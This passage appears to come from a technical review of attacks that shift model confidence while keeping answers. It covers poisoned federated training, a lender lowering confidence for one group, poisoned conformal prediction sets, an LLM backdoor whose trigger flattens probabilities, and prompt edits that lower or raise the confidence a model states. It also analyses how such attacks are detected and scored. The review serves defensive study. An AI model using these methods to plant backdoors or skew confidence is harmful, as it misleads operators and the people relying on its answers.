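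Lee and colleagues expect operators who monitor loss to miss the attack too, but their figures only partly support this. The overconfidence attacks raised the loss by 26% to 53%, which an operator could notice if they knew roughly what loss to expect. The underconfidence attacks raised it by at most 7%, and on CIFAR-100, where they made an overconfident model less overconfident, the loss fell slightly.

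Average confidence, calculated as accuracy minus signed ECE, also changed a great deal, rising from 69% to 81% on CIFAR-10. A server could measure average confidence on unlabelled images, but it would have no clean earlier model for comparison, because the attackers took part from the start. Counting changed answers doesn't help either, since models from two honest training runs also give different answers on some images.

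These models were not very accurate, which left a lot of room for overconfidence. As shown earlier, raising every confidence to 1 produces an ECE equal to the error rate. That ECE is about 32% for the CIFAR-10 model, but it would be 5% for a model with 95% accuracy.

### What the server can check

Servers often look for participants whose updates differ from those produced by honest training. Lee and colleagues measured this difference with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two updates change the model in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Updates trained at temperatures from 0.2 to 5 had a similarity of 0.90 to 0.99 with the honest update. The highest similarity was 0.31 for label flipping, in which the attacker trains on systematically wrong labels, and 0.04 for updates with added random noise.

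This comparison favours the confidence attack because the other two were not designed to avoid detection. The label-flipping attack changed every label, and in a related test the model's accuracy was only 1.8% to 3.3%, compared with 64.4% after honest training. An attacker who wanted only a few specific wrong answers could mislabel far fewer examples. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers shape harmful updates to resemble honest ones. Their experiment shows that a confidence attack can resemble honest training, but not that it does so better than a carefully disguised misclassification attack.

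The attack shows up much more clearly in signed ECE than in accuracy. Lee and colleagues tracked both round by round on CIFAR-10. The accuracy curves for different temperatures almost coincided, while the signed ECE curves moved apart in the expected directions. Signed ECE already differed from its value under honest training when only 10% of participants were malicious, and at 40% the difference was 18 to 19 points.

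By the formula used earlier, a server needs only about 100 labelled images to detect a change in signed ECE from −0.84% to −13.43%.

A server can't easily know what signed ECE to expect. Lee and colleagues could compare attacked runs with honest ones, but a server has only one run. Honest training gave a signed ECE of +3% on MNIST and −16% on CIFAR-100, and the value also depends on how much the participants' data differ. The server would need a reference value, for example from a trial run with trusted participants.

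A single calibration score for the whole model can also hide poor calibration in one part of its work. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) points out that averaging can mask high ECE in individual participants' models, and that the server's test data may not cover the field in which the model is overconfident.

The attackers can't raise the temperature without limit. At high temperatures the probabilities of all classes become nearly equal during training, so the updates carry little information about which class is right. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell noticeably once the temperature reached about 10, so an ordinary accuracy monitor could catch the attack.

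### Filtering updates and correcting the finished model

Some servers use averaging rules that reduce the influence of suspicious updates. Lee and colleagues tested three:

- MultiKrum keeps the updates that agree best with the majority.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other too closely.
- FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point the same way as one the server computes on its own trusted data.

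With MultiKrum and FoolsGold, accuracy dropped below about 50%, and the attack still shifted confidence. FLTrust kept accuracy much higher and reduced the overconfidence, but the model remained strongly underconfident when attackers used low temperatures. Rules that trust the majority are also weak here because, with 13 attackers among 50 participants and five picked per round, attackers are the majority in about one round in ten.

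The server can also try to correct the finished model. If every participant had trained at temperature 5, dividing the scores by 5 should largely undo the effect. But when only some participants are malicious, the averaged model is probably not just a rescaled honest model. Lee and colleagues tried four correction methods with 10 to 500 labelled images. Ordinary temperature scaling worked best but did not always restore good calibration, and the other methods sometimes made signed ECE worse. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) describes calibration in federated learning as largely unexplored, so better corrections may be possible.

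How worrying these results are depends partly on how many participants an attacker can control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that studies of poisoned federated learning should assume realistic conditions, and it questions how effective such attacks are against simple defences. To control about a quarter of the participants, an attacker would need 250,000 phones in a network of a million, but only two or three hospitals in a network of ten. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker may have to break a phone's built-in security to change how it trains.

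### Which harms operators would notice

Lee and colleagues also ran three case studies, in which a quarter of the participants were again malicious.

The first was a heart-rhythm classifier that sends any answer with confidence below 0.9 to a clinician. An overconfidence attack raised the number of wrong answers that skipped review from 250 to 1,812, a 7.2-fold increase. Lee and colleagues call these missed critical cases, but the count includes all wrong answers that skipped review, even false alarms about healthy patients. An underconfidence attack raised the number of correct answers sent for review from 1,647 to 8,465.

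The second was a program that finds cars and other objects in street scenes. It considers 100 candidate objects per picture, estimates the probability that nothing is there for each one, and keeps only the candidates for which this probability is low enough. Training at a temperature of 0.2 lowered these probabilities, so the program marked far too many objects. Training at a temperature of 5 made it mark almost none.

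The third was GPT-2, an early language model that writes by repeatedly drawing the next word at random from the more probable ones. Training at a temperature of 0.5 flattened the probabilities, so unlikely words came up more often. In the published example, the attacked model continued a sentence about Abraham Lincoln with repetitions, false statements and stray symbols.

An operator could notice most of these harms without a calibration score:

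| System | Effect of the attack | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| Heart monitoring | Too many correct answers go to review | A much longer review queue |
| Heart monitoring | Wrong answers skip review | A shorter queue, then errors that surface later, if at all |
| Street scenes | The program marks too many objects | Pictures full of false boxes |
| Street scenes | The program misses real objects | Cars without boxes |
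| Text | The model picks unlikely words | Garbled sentences |

Only the overconfident heart monitor fails in a way that is hard to notice, and its shorter queue might even look like an improvement. In the other two systems, confidence helps determine the output itself. If a program marked no cars, an ordinary test of how many it finds would show this. Lee and colleagues say that standard accuracy measures remained largely unchanged in all three cases, but they give no accuracy figures. Some of the extra unreviewed errors in the heart study could therefore come from a less accurate model.

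### An owner who lowers confidence for one group

In the loan example from Rabanser and colleagues, the lender itself makes the model unsure about people the lender does not want as customers. Their attack, Mirage, retrains a finished model. The training is normal for most people, but for the target group it teaches the model to give the correct answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives.

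They tried this on several datasets. The last column gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin the attack moves the group into.

| Data | Target group | Share of cases | Accuracy in the group | ECE | Gap in the target bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% → 92.2% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Faces (guessing age) | White men | 22.9% | 61.7% → 61.8% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
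| Loans | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6% → 93.7% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Incomes | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% → 76.3% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case. Accuracy within the group hardly changed either, so a regulator who compared the model's accuracy across groups would find nothing wrong.

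Rabanser and colleagues also tested a version that gives the correct answer no more probability than the others, so the model's answers can change. On the loan data, accuracy within the group fell from 93.6% to 51.3%, but overall accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Detecting an overall drop that small would take about 10,600 labelled cases, more than the 9,000 in their test set. Like the diluted attacks described earlier, this attack is easier to detect than Mirage only if someone checks the group separately.

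A regulator could also count how many applicants from each group are sent to review, which requires no repayment records. But the lender could reply that the group is harder to assess. To disprove this, the regulator would need a calibration audit, which would show that the model is nearly always right about these people despite its low confidence.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor first needs labelled cases from the affected group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the audit data, the attack became harder to detect. When they removed the whole group, the audit showed only slight underconfidence, probably because the attack had also affected similar people outside the group.

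The auditor should also collect these cases independently, because a lender that supplies the audit data can choose cases that make its model look good. Independent data cost more, especially since the lender shouldn't have seen the cases.

Next, the auditor has to decide how much miscalibration to tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 might be a realistic allowance for ordinary imperfection. With a limit of 0.03, the attacked loan and income models would pass, while the unattacked versions of the two image models would fail. Their audit avoids part of this problem by checking each bin separately. The gaps of 0.11 and 0.09 in the target bins are well above 0.03, though each bin needs enough cases to rule out chance.

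ECE may also make the attack look easier to catch than it is. Willow trees are 1% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, so changing only their confidences could raise ECE by at most 0.02. ECE rose by 0.12, which suggests that the retraining changed the model's confidence on other pictures too. A more careful attacker might avoid changing those.

An auditor who suspects a particular group can compare confidence and accuracy within that group. On the loan data, the attack aimed for a confidence of 0.6 in a group where the model was right 94% of the time, a gap of 0.34. The gap in the whole bin was only 0.11 because the bin also contained applicants the model was genuinely unsure about.

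The lender could try a milder attack to avoid detection. In one version that lowered confidence less, the gap in the loan model's target bin shrank to 0.04. But the group's confidences then overlapped much more with everyone else's, so the lender could no longer send the group to review without also sending many applicants it wanted to keep.

Finally, the auditor needs the cryptographic proof described earlier, which takes longer for larger models. On a laptop it took 0.42 seconds per loan case, or about an hour for all 9,000 cases. For the face model, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per picture, or 18 days for the 4,741 pictures in the test set.

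### Poisoned prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence. A larger set means more doubt. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) describes the common version, in which the operator sets aside some labelled cases and records the probability the model gives to each case's true class. The operator then picks a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new case, the set contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produce a set of two classes.

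If new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time on average. This share is called coverage. Because the operator chooses the threshold after training, the guarantee holds for any model, even one trained on poisoned data, as long as the cases used to set the threshold are clean. Monitoring overall coverage therefore can't reveal the poisoning, just as monitoring accuracy can't reveal an attack that preserves every answer.

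*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an attack meant to change the prediction sets for chosen targets while keeping their predicted labels the same. The attacker plants slightly altered pictures in the training data and does not need to know the model's parameters. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% of the training data shrank the targets' sets by 48%, from an average of 2 classes to about 1, which users would take as a sign of near certainty. Coverage stayed close to that of the clean model, and most predicted labels did not change.

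Three defences against ordinary data poisoning weakened the attack but did not stop it. In one comparison, the sets shrank by 46% without a defence and by 34% to 39% with one. The comparison included no misclassification attacks, so it is not evidence that the defences work better against those.

Checking coverage separately for different kinds of cases can reveal more than the overall figure. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), for example, an attacker targeted a model already in use that answered four-option questions. The attacker chose the 10% of questions on which the model was least confident, without knowing the correct answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Averaged over all questions, that is a fall of only about four percentage points.

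Scholten and Günnemann propose a defence that doesn't depend on noticing the attack. They split the training data into parts, train a classifier on each, and use the classifiers' votes in place of one model's probabilities. Adding one poisoned example can then affect only one vote. They also split the cases used to set the threshold, build a prediction set from each part, and keep only the classes that appear in enough of the sets. For a limited number of poisoned examples, they can prove that an attacker cannot remove a class from a given prediction set or add one to it.

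## Language models and whether the answer really stays the same

An image classifier gives each picture one class, so anyone can check whether an attack changed the answer. A language model writes text, often with some randomness, and can express confidence in more than one way. Whether an attack can change only the confidence depends on which kind of confidence the operator uses and how the system picks its answer.

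### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. Many commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. They can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

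| Kind of confidence | What "the same answer" means | Can the confidence change alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The same letter has the highest probability | Yes, if the system always takes the most probable letter |
| Stated confidence | The text has the same letter or meaning, apart from the stated number | Yes, because the number is a separate piece of text |
| Agreement across samples | The same answer is the most common one | Only if some of the individual answers change |

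Many systems draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.90, and an attack lowers this to 0.25 and gives each of the five other letters 0.15. The right letter is still the most probable, so a system that always takes the top letter still answers correctly. The accuracy of a system that draws at random falls from 90% to 25%, which an accuracy monitor would quickly detect.

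When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, it is calculated from the answers themselves. If nine of ten samples are A and an attack reduces this to six, A is still the most common answer, but three individual answers have changed. The attacker also can't fully control which answer wins the vote. If each sample has a 60% chance of being A and is otherwise B, then B wins a vote of ten about 17% of the time, and another 20% of votes are ties.

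In free text, a model can also give the same answer in many wordings. Suppose it answers "Paris" with probability 0.6, "It is Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.1. An attack that makes the first two equally likely lowers the probability of the wording "Paris" to 0.45, although the total probability of answers that mean Paris is still 0.9.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, count two answers as the same if GPT-4o judges that they have the same meaning, but acknowledge that such a judge may be biased. A defender who compares exact wording instead will count harmless rephrasing as changed answers. The attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues avoids both problems by keeping the text identical, but that is a much stricter condition than most attackers need to meet.

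### A trigger that flattens the probabilities

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the closest equivalent to the attacks on image classifiers. They gave four open models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger makes the model unsure about multiple-choice questions and is meant to leave its top choice unchanged. It was a short inserted phrase, a small change in the wording of the prompt, or a rewrite in Shakespearean English.

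The attackers fine-tuned each model on 2,000 questions, half of them with a trigger. For these, one part of the training loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal. With K options it is

sum over options k of (1/K) × ln[(1/K) / p(k)]

This is zero when all the options are equally likely, so on its own it gives the model no reason to keep its original answer in front. A second part, −ln p(y), rewards the model for giving a high probability to its original answer y. If both parts apply to a question with the trigger, and the first has weight λ, the loss is lowest when

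p(y) = (λ/K + 1) / (λ + 1)

and each other option has probability (λ/K) / (λ + 1). With six options and a weight of 9, these are 0.25 and 0.15. The target has the same form as the one Rabanser and colleagues used to make a lender's model unsure about certain applicants. A trained model only approximates its target, though, and when the lead is small, a small error can change the answer.

Zeng and colleagues compare accuracy with and without the trigger and conclude that the top choice does not change. Equal accuracy does not prove this, as the compressed models described earlier show. Comparing the answers one by one would settle the question.

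With the inserted phrase, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B. Zeng and colleagues measured success in two ways and reported the lower rate. One measure counts any rise in entropy, which is how evenly the probability is spread over the options. The other counts any growth in the conformal prediction set, even by one answer. A rate of 100% therefore means that uncertainty rose on every question, but possibly by very little. For example, if the top option falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and the other five share the rest equally, entropy rises from 0.49 to 0.52, out of a maximum of 1.79 for six options, and this counts as a success under the first measure.

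This also makes the results of the defences hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues tried three on one model, Mistral-7B:

| Defence | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further training on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| A filter that removes unexpected words | 98% |
| Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero | 76.8% |

Further training could have removed most of the extra uncertainty without lowering the success rate from 100%, as long as some of it remained on every question. Zeng and colleagues did not test the defences on a backdoor that causes wrong answers, so their figures do not show that confidence backdoors are harder to remove.

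The backdoor also worked less reliably on unfamiliar material. On medical questions, its success rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral-7B but stayed high for the other models. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral-7B and stayed at 100% for the others.

An operator who tests the model on ordinary questions will find nothing wrong with its accuracy or calibration, because the trigger is absent. This is true of any well-made backdoor, including one that causes wrong answers. Once people start using the trigger, a backdoor that causes wrong answers can lower the measured accuracy, while one that flattens the probabilities produces a cluster of unusually low confidences, which an operator can see without labels.

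### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that models state in their answers. Their attacks make small changes to the wording of a question and keep those that lower the stated number, as long as the new text stays similar to the original. They attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on three sets of questions and asked for the confidence in four ways. This gave 24 settings with 200 questions each. They also ran some of the attacks on two larger models.

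| Model | Attack | Average fall in confidence (points) | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Random word edits | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word edits | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | Random word edits | 6.6 | 25.0% | 58.4% |

The percentages appear to cover all the questions the model first got right or wrong, including those where its confidence did not fall. In one setting, for example, the published figures match the synonym attack changing 20 of 126 right answers and 14 of 74 wrong ones.

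The averages weight every setting equally, including one in which Llama-3-8B seems to have answered only 7 of 200 questions correctly. The questions had four options, so guessing would have given about 50 correct answers. The program that read the model's answers may have failed in that setting. Even excluding it, the attacks clearly changed many answers.

### Why so many answers changed

In a classifier, the confidence and the answer come from the same scores, so an attacker can watch the confidence to see how close the answer is to changing, and stop before it does. When a language model states its confidence, it is writing more text, and that text may have little to do with the scores that decided the answer.

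Obadinma and Zhu found that the confidence Llama-3-8B states is only weakly related to the confidence computed from its token probabilities. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the synonym attack lowered the average stated confidence from 43.0% to 26.7%, while the computed confidence rose slightly, from 92.3% to 93.7%. An attacker who watches only the stated confidence therefore gets little warning that the answer is about to change.

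The design of the attacks also contributed. Obadinma and Zhu wanted to find out how often they could change answers, so they allowed changes and stopped each attack once the answer changed. Each new edit gives the answer another chance to change, and successful attacks with random word edits took about nine attempts on average. If a single edit changes the answer 5% of the time, nine edits in a row will change it 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹).

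Some answers would have changed without a skilled attacker. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu added random words about uncertainty to GPT-3.5's instructions. This changed 5.9% of the right answers and 20.6% of the wrong ones but lowered confidence by only 0.8 points.

### What accuracy monitoring would show

Changing a model's answers does not always lower its accuracy. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer normally makes it right. When GPT-4o answered these questions directly, the published percentages imply that random word edits changed 47 of 126 right answers and 53 of 74 wrong ones. If every new answer was a valid "true" or "false", accuracy would have risen from 63% to 66%. Average confidence fell from 88.6% to 82.5%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy would have shrunk from about 26 points to 17.

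Obadinma and Zhu's calibration figures support this calculation, with ECE in this setting falling from 0.259 to 0.178. The attack had made an overconfident model better calibrated, so an operator who looked only at accuracy or ECE would have seen an improvement. Rerunning the original questions and comparing the answers one by one would have shown that half had changed.

When a question has four options, a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer, so accuracy is more likely to fall. On medical questions that GPT-4o answered step by step, random word edits appear to have changed 40 of 165 right answers and 19 of 35 wrong ones. Even if all 19 became right, accuracy would have fallen from 82.5% to 72%. An operator would need about 100 labelled answers to detect a fall of that size. ECE also rose from 0.097 to 0.229.

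### Keeping the stated answer fixed

Obadinma and Zhu also tested the random word edits with a rule that rejected any edit that changed the answer. Average confidence still fell by 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 points for GPT-3.5. Without that rule, the drops calculated from their figures were about 10 and 5 points, so the rule weakened the attack very little. It does require the attacker to check the answer after every edit, as in the attacks on image classifiers.

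An attacker who prepares one text for many questions cannot check each answer, but may not need to. In another experiment, Obadinma and Zhu used an automated search to write a natural-sounding passage that lowers confidence, and added it to the model's instructions. GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by 6.7 points, about eight times as much as with the random words. But the passage changed 6.5% of the right answers and 25.9% of the wrong ones, hardly more than the random words did.

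Asking directly for a low confidence score worked even better. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the request lowered its average stated confidence by 48.7 points and changed 7.3% of the right answers. But anyone who reads the prompt will see the request.

Direct requests can also raise stated confidence. Adding "I'm 100% Confident" to each question raised GPT-3.5's average from about 69% to 97% when the model rated every step of its reasoning. With the other three ways of asking for confidence, the average was already above 90% and rose by 5 to 8 points. Obadinma and Zhu designed their less obvious attacks only to lower confidence. They expected attacks that raise it to have less room for an increase because the models were already so confident. Their results therefore provide little evidence about less obvious attacks that raise confidence, which could be more harmful because they would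 lead people to accept wrong answers.

### Filters and repeated questions

Two filters usually failed to catch the added passages. One blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, with the threshold set so that it blocks no normal prompts. It caught more than half of the successfully attacked prompts in only one of nine tests on Llama-3-8B. The other filter, which looks for gibberish, caught none of these prompts in five tests and all of them in one. Unlike the study of image detectors, this experiment included no attacks designed to cause wrong answers, so it cannot show which kind of attack is easier to detect.

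A defender could also reword a prompt and see whether the confidence changes. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, with ten wordings of the instructions and no attacker involved. On two of the question sets, stated confidence typically varied by only one or two percentage points among wordings that produced answers with the same meaning, so a shift of 20 points would stand out.

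But Obadinma and Zhu found that rewording whole prompts changed the stated confidence on at least a third of the questions, even without an attack. This is compatible with the results of Xia and colleagues, who changed only the instructions, not the questions, and ignored cases where the meaning of the answer changed. A defender who wants few false alarms should probably do the same, though this may leave an attacker's changes to the question in place.

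### Whether wrong answers come with low confidence

Attacks that cause wrong answers can also change a language model's confidence. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) tested misleading prompts on several small models and found that successful attacks came with higher uncertainty in the token probabilities. It suggests using that uncertainty as a warning sign. An operator who records token probabilities might notice a misclassification attack without labels, unless the attacker also raises the model's confidence.

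Stated confidence gives a much weaker warning. Obadinma and Zhu gave GPT-3.5 film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, but average stated confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. Xia and colleagues also found that most confidence estimates barely change when a model gives an answer with a different meaning. Some estimates depend mainly on the question, so a right answer and a wrong one can receive almost the same confidence.

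The difference between the two kinds of attack is smaller if a model is as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones. A user who sees a single case then gets no warning of a misclassification attack either, and has to know the subject to spot the mistake.

### When confidence decides which model answers

In a cascade, such as the device-and-cloud system in *GateDrain*, a small model passes a question to a larger one only when its confidence is low. An attack on the small model's confidence can change the answer the user receives, even if neither model's own answer changes.

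Take the earlier example of a model that gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 54 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 26 are right. The system sends those 40 questions to a large model, which gets 36 of them right. Suppose the large model would also get 57 of the other 60 right:

| Attack on the small model's confidence | Questions sent to the large model | Right answers from the whole system |
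|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 |
| Raise every confidence above the threshold | 0 | 80 |
| Lower every confidence below the threshold | 100 | 93 |
| Swap 14 wrong answers with 14 right ones | 40 | At most 80 |

The overconfidence attack lowers the system's accuracy from 90% to 80%. An operator could detect this drop with only about 70 labelled answers, but would miss it if they tested each model separately. The underconfidence attack raises accuracy, but the operator pays for two and a half times as many calls to the large model.

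The swap is harder to notice because the number of calls stays the same. The small model now keeps 20 questions it gets wrong, so even a perfect large model could not bring the number of correct answers above 80. The operator needs labels to see this, but ordinary accuracy monitoring of the final answers is enough.

### Newer models and systems in use

The models attacked by Zeng and colleagues and by Obadinma and Zhu date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones are now in use. Larger models seem somewhat more resistant. On average, random word edits changed about 55% of Llama-3-8B's right answers but 27% of Llama-3-70B's, and the larger model's confidence also fell about half as much. Two models are too few to predict how current ones would behave.

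More recent work does not suggest the problem has gone away. The answer-preserving attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues dates from 2026, and *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the subject in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Companies already build products that rely on models' stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu mention a service that scores how far users can trust a model's answers, a tool that helps engineers decide whether to accept a diagnosis of a cloud failure, and a product that scores conversations with customers. They warn that attacks could disrupt such systems but describe no attack on any of them.

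Their main example is hypothetical. A lawyer uses a language model to search old cases and reads only those that the model marks as relevant with high confidence. An attacker alters the stored cases so that the model's confidence falls, and the lawyer misses relevant ones. Checking the cases the model recommended would not reveal this. The lawyer would have to read a random sample of the rest, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

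## How to measure the success of a confidence attack

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. An answer-preserving attack scores zero on this measure by design, however much it changes the model's confidence.

A yes-or-no test is a poor measure of a confidence attack, because the attack can do a little damage or a lot. If a study counts every change in the intended direction as a success, as Zeng and colleagues did, a tiny change counts as much as a large one. A tester needs to know how much the confidence changed, but the obvious ways to measure this give different rankings of which attacks are worst.

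### Three attacks on the same 100 answers

Take again the model that gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 54 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.65, of which 26 are right. The questions now have four options, so confidence can fall below 0.5 without changing the answer. The operator accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to reviewers. Three attacks leave every answer as it was:

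- An overconfidence attack raises 0.9 to 0.99 and 0.65 to 0.90.
- An underconfidence attack lowers 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.65 to 0.45.
- The swap described earlier raises 14 wrong answers from 0.65 to 0.9 and lowers 14 right answers from 0.9 to 0.65.

| Measure | No attack | Overconfidence | Underconfidence | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in confidence | – | +0.154 | −0.290 | 0 |
| Change on right answers | – | +0.142 | −0.301 | −0.044 |
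| Change on wrong answers | – | +0.202 | −0.245 | +0.175 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.154 | 0.290 | 0.280 |
| Signed ECE | 0 | −0.154 | +0.290 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov error | 0 | 0.154 | 0.290 | 0.140 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.175 | 0.235 | 0.215 |
| Log loss | 0.454 | 0.631 | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| AURC | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
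| Right answers sent to review | 26 | 0 | 80 | 40 |

The underconfidence attack is the most damaging of the three by ECE and Brier score, yet it is the only one under which no wrong answers are accepted. The swap is the most damaging by log loss, AUROC and AURC. The overconfidence attack more than triples the number of accepted errors but leaves AUROC and AURC unchanged.

### How far the confidence moved

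A tester can calculate the average change in confidence without labels, and the result is exact for the questions tested. It is meaningful only for questions where the model's answer stayed the same. If a model switches from A with confidence 0.9 to B with confidence 0.6, its confidence in A has fallen to 0.4 or less, not to 0.6.

Rises and falls in confidence cancel out in the average, so the swap scores 0. Averaging separately over right and wrong answers reveals the swap, but requires labels showing which answers are right.

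The average also gives equal weight to equal changes in confidence, wherever they occur on the scale. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the implied error rate from 10% to 1%, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.64 cuts it only from 45% to 36%.

### Calibration error without bins

The underconfidence attack and the swap have almost the same ECE, although they affect the operator very differently. Signed ECE does not detect the swap at all.

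Obadinma and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) error mentioned earlier, which uses no bins. With the n answers sorted from least to most confident, c(j) as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p(j) as the confidence,

KS error = maximum over i of | (1/n) × sum over j ≤ i of (c(j) − p(j)) |

When an attack makes the model overconfident or underconfident throughout, the running sum keeps moving in one direction, so the KS error equals the gap between accuracy and average confidence. In the swap, the sum rises to 0.14 over the 40 less confident answers, all of which are right, and returns to zero over the other 60. The KS error is therefore 0.14, which is enough to detect the swap but only half the ECE.

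Comparing the KS error with the plain gap can also suggest that an attack has damaged the ranking. After the maximum miscalibration attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet50, accuracy was 0.881 and average confidence was 0.502, so the running sum ended at 0.379. The KS error was 0.497, so the sum must have peaked near 0.50 and then dropped by 0.118, almost exactly the model's error rate of 0.119. This would happen if nearly all the wrong answers came last, with confidences close to 1.

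The KS error is less noisy than ECE. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 80% of the time, chance alone produces a KS error of about 1.25 × 0.4/√n, or 0.016 with 1,000 labels. On the same 1,000 labels, ECE would be about 0.04 with 15 bins that each hold the same number of examples.

### When calibration error falls under attack

In four of the six black-box comparisons by Obadinma and colleagues, the overconfidence attack lowered ECE:

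| Model and images | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.882 → 0.974 | 0.064 → 0.043 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.825 → 0.881 | 0.137 → 0.081 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.922 → 0.976 | 0.040 → 0.029 |
| ResNet50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936 → 0.992 | 0.035 → 0.028 |

The four models whose expected calibration error (ECE) fell were underconfident before the attack, while the two whose ECE rose were already overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the attack moved the transformer's average confidence from 5.3 points below its accuracy to 3.9 points above it. Its ECE fell because the gap was smaller, even though the model had become overconfident.

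The KS error can fall too. The white-box version of the attack raised the same transformer's average confidence to 0.928, close to its accuracy, and the KS error dropped from 0.054 to 0.017.

Attacks during training can have the same effect. When Lee and colleagues had malicious participants train at a temperature of 2 on MNIST, ECE fell from 3.11% to 0.85% and signed ECE went from +3.06% to −0.56%, while the Brier score stayed at 0.13 and log loss at 0.29. Lee and colleagues caution that the fall in ECE mainly reflects a shift from underconfidence towards overconfidence and does not guarantee a more reliable model. At a temperature of 3, ECE was 2.78%, still below its starting value, but signed ECE had moved by 5.8 points and log loss had risen to 0.32.

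An underconfidence attack can likewise improve an overconfident model. On CIFAR-100, training at a temperature of 0.25 cut ECE from 15.59% to 7.93% and log loss from 2.71 to 2.61.

Whether a confidence attack succeeded depends on whose point of view the tester takes. Suppose an underconfident model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.75, of which 57 are right, and 40 with confidence 0.60, of which 28 are right. An attacker raises these confidences to 0.95 and 0.85. ECE falls from 0.16 to 0.06, and the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.12. If the operator accepts answers only above a confidence of 0.8, it accepted none before the attack and now accepts all 100, including 15 wrong ones. An attacker who wanted those 15 accepted has succeeded. The operator may still be better off, because 85 right answers no longer need review. A fall in ECE can therefore reflect a real improvement on average while hiding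 what the attacker gained.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score, as before, is the average of (c(i) − p(i))². Log loss uses the same two quantities:

log loss = −average of [c(i) × ln p(i) + (1 − c(i)) × ln(1 − p(i))]

These versions use only the confidence in the chosen answer. Lee and colleagues use versions that cover every class, so their scores can also change when an attack moves probability among the classes the model did not choose.

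Both are proper scoring rules, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) informally describes as scores that are best when the predicted probabilities match the true proportions.

ECE lacks this property in the strict sense, because a useless forecast can also reach the best possible value. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, on questions where half the answers were right. Its ECE was 0.00, but its Brier score was 0.25, and its confidence did not help tell right answers from wrong ones.

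In the example with 100 answers, an attacker could exploit this by setting every confidence to 0.8, without knowing which answers were right. ECE would stay at 0 and average confidence at 0.80. The Brier score would rise only from 0.145 to 0.160, but AUROC would fall to 0.5, the value for guessing. A histogram of confidences would expose the attack immediately, since all 100 would be identical.

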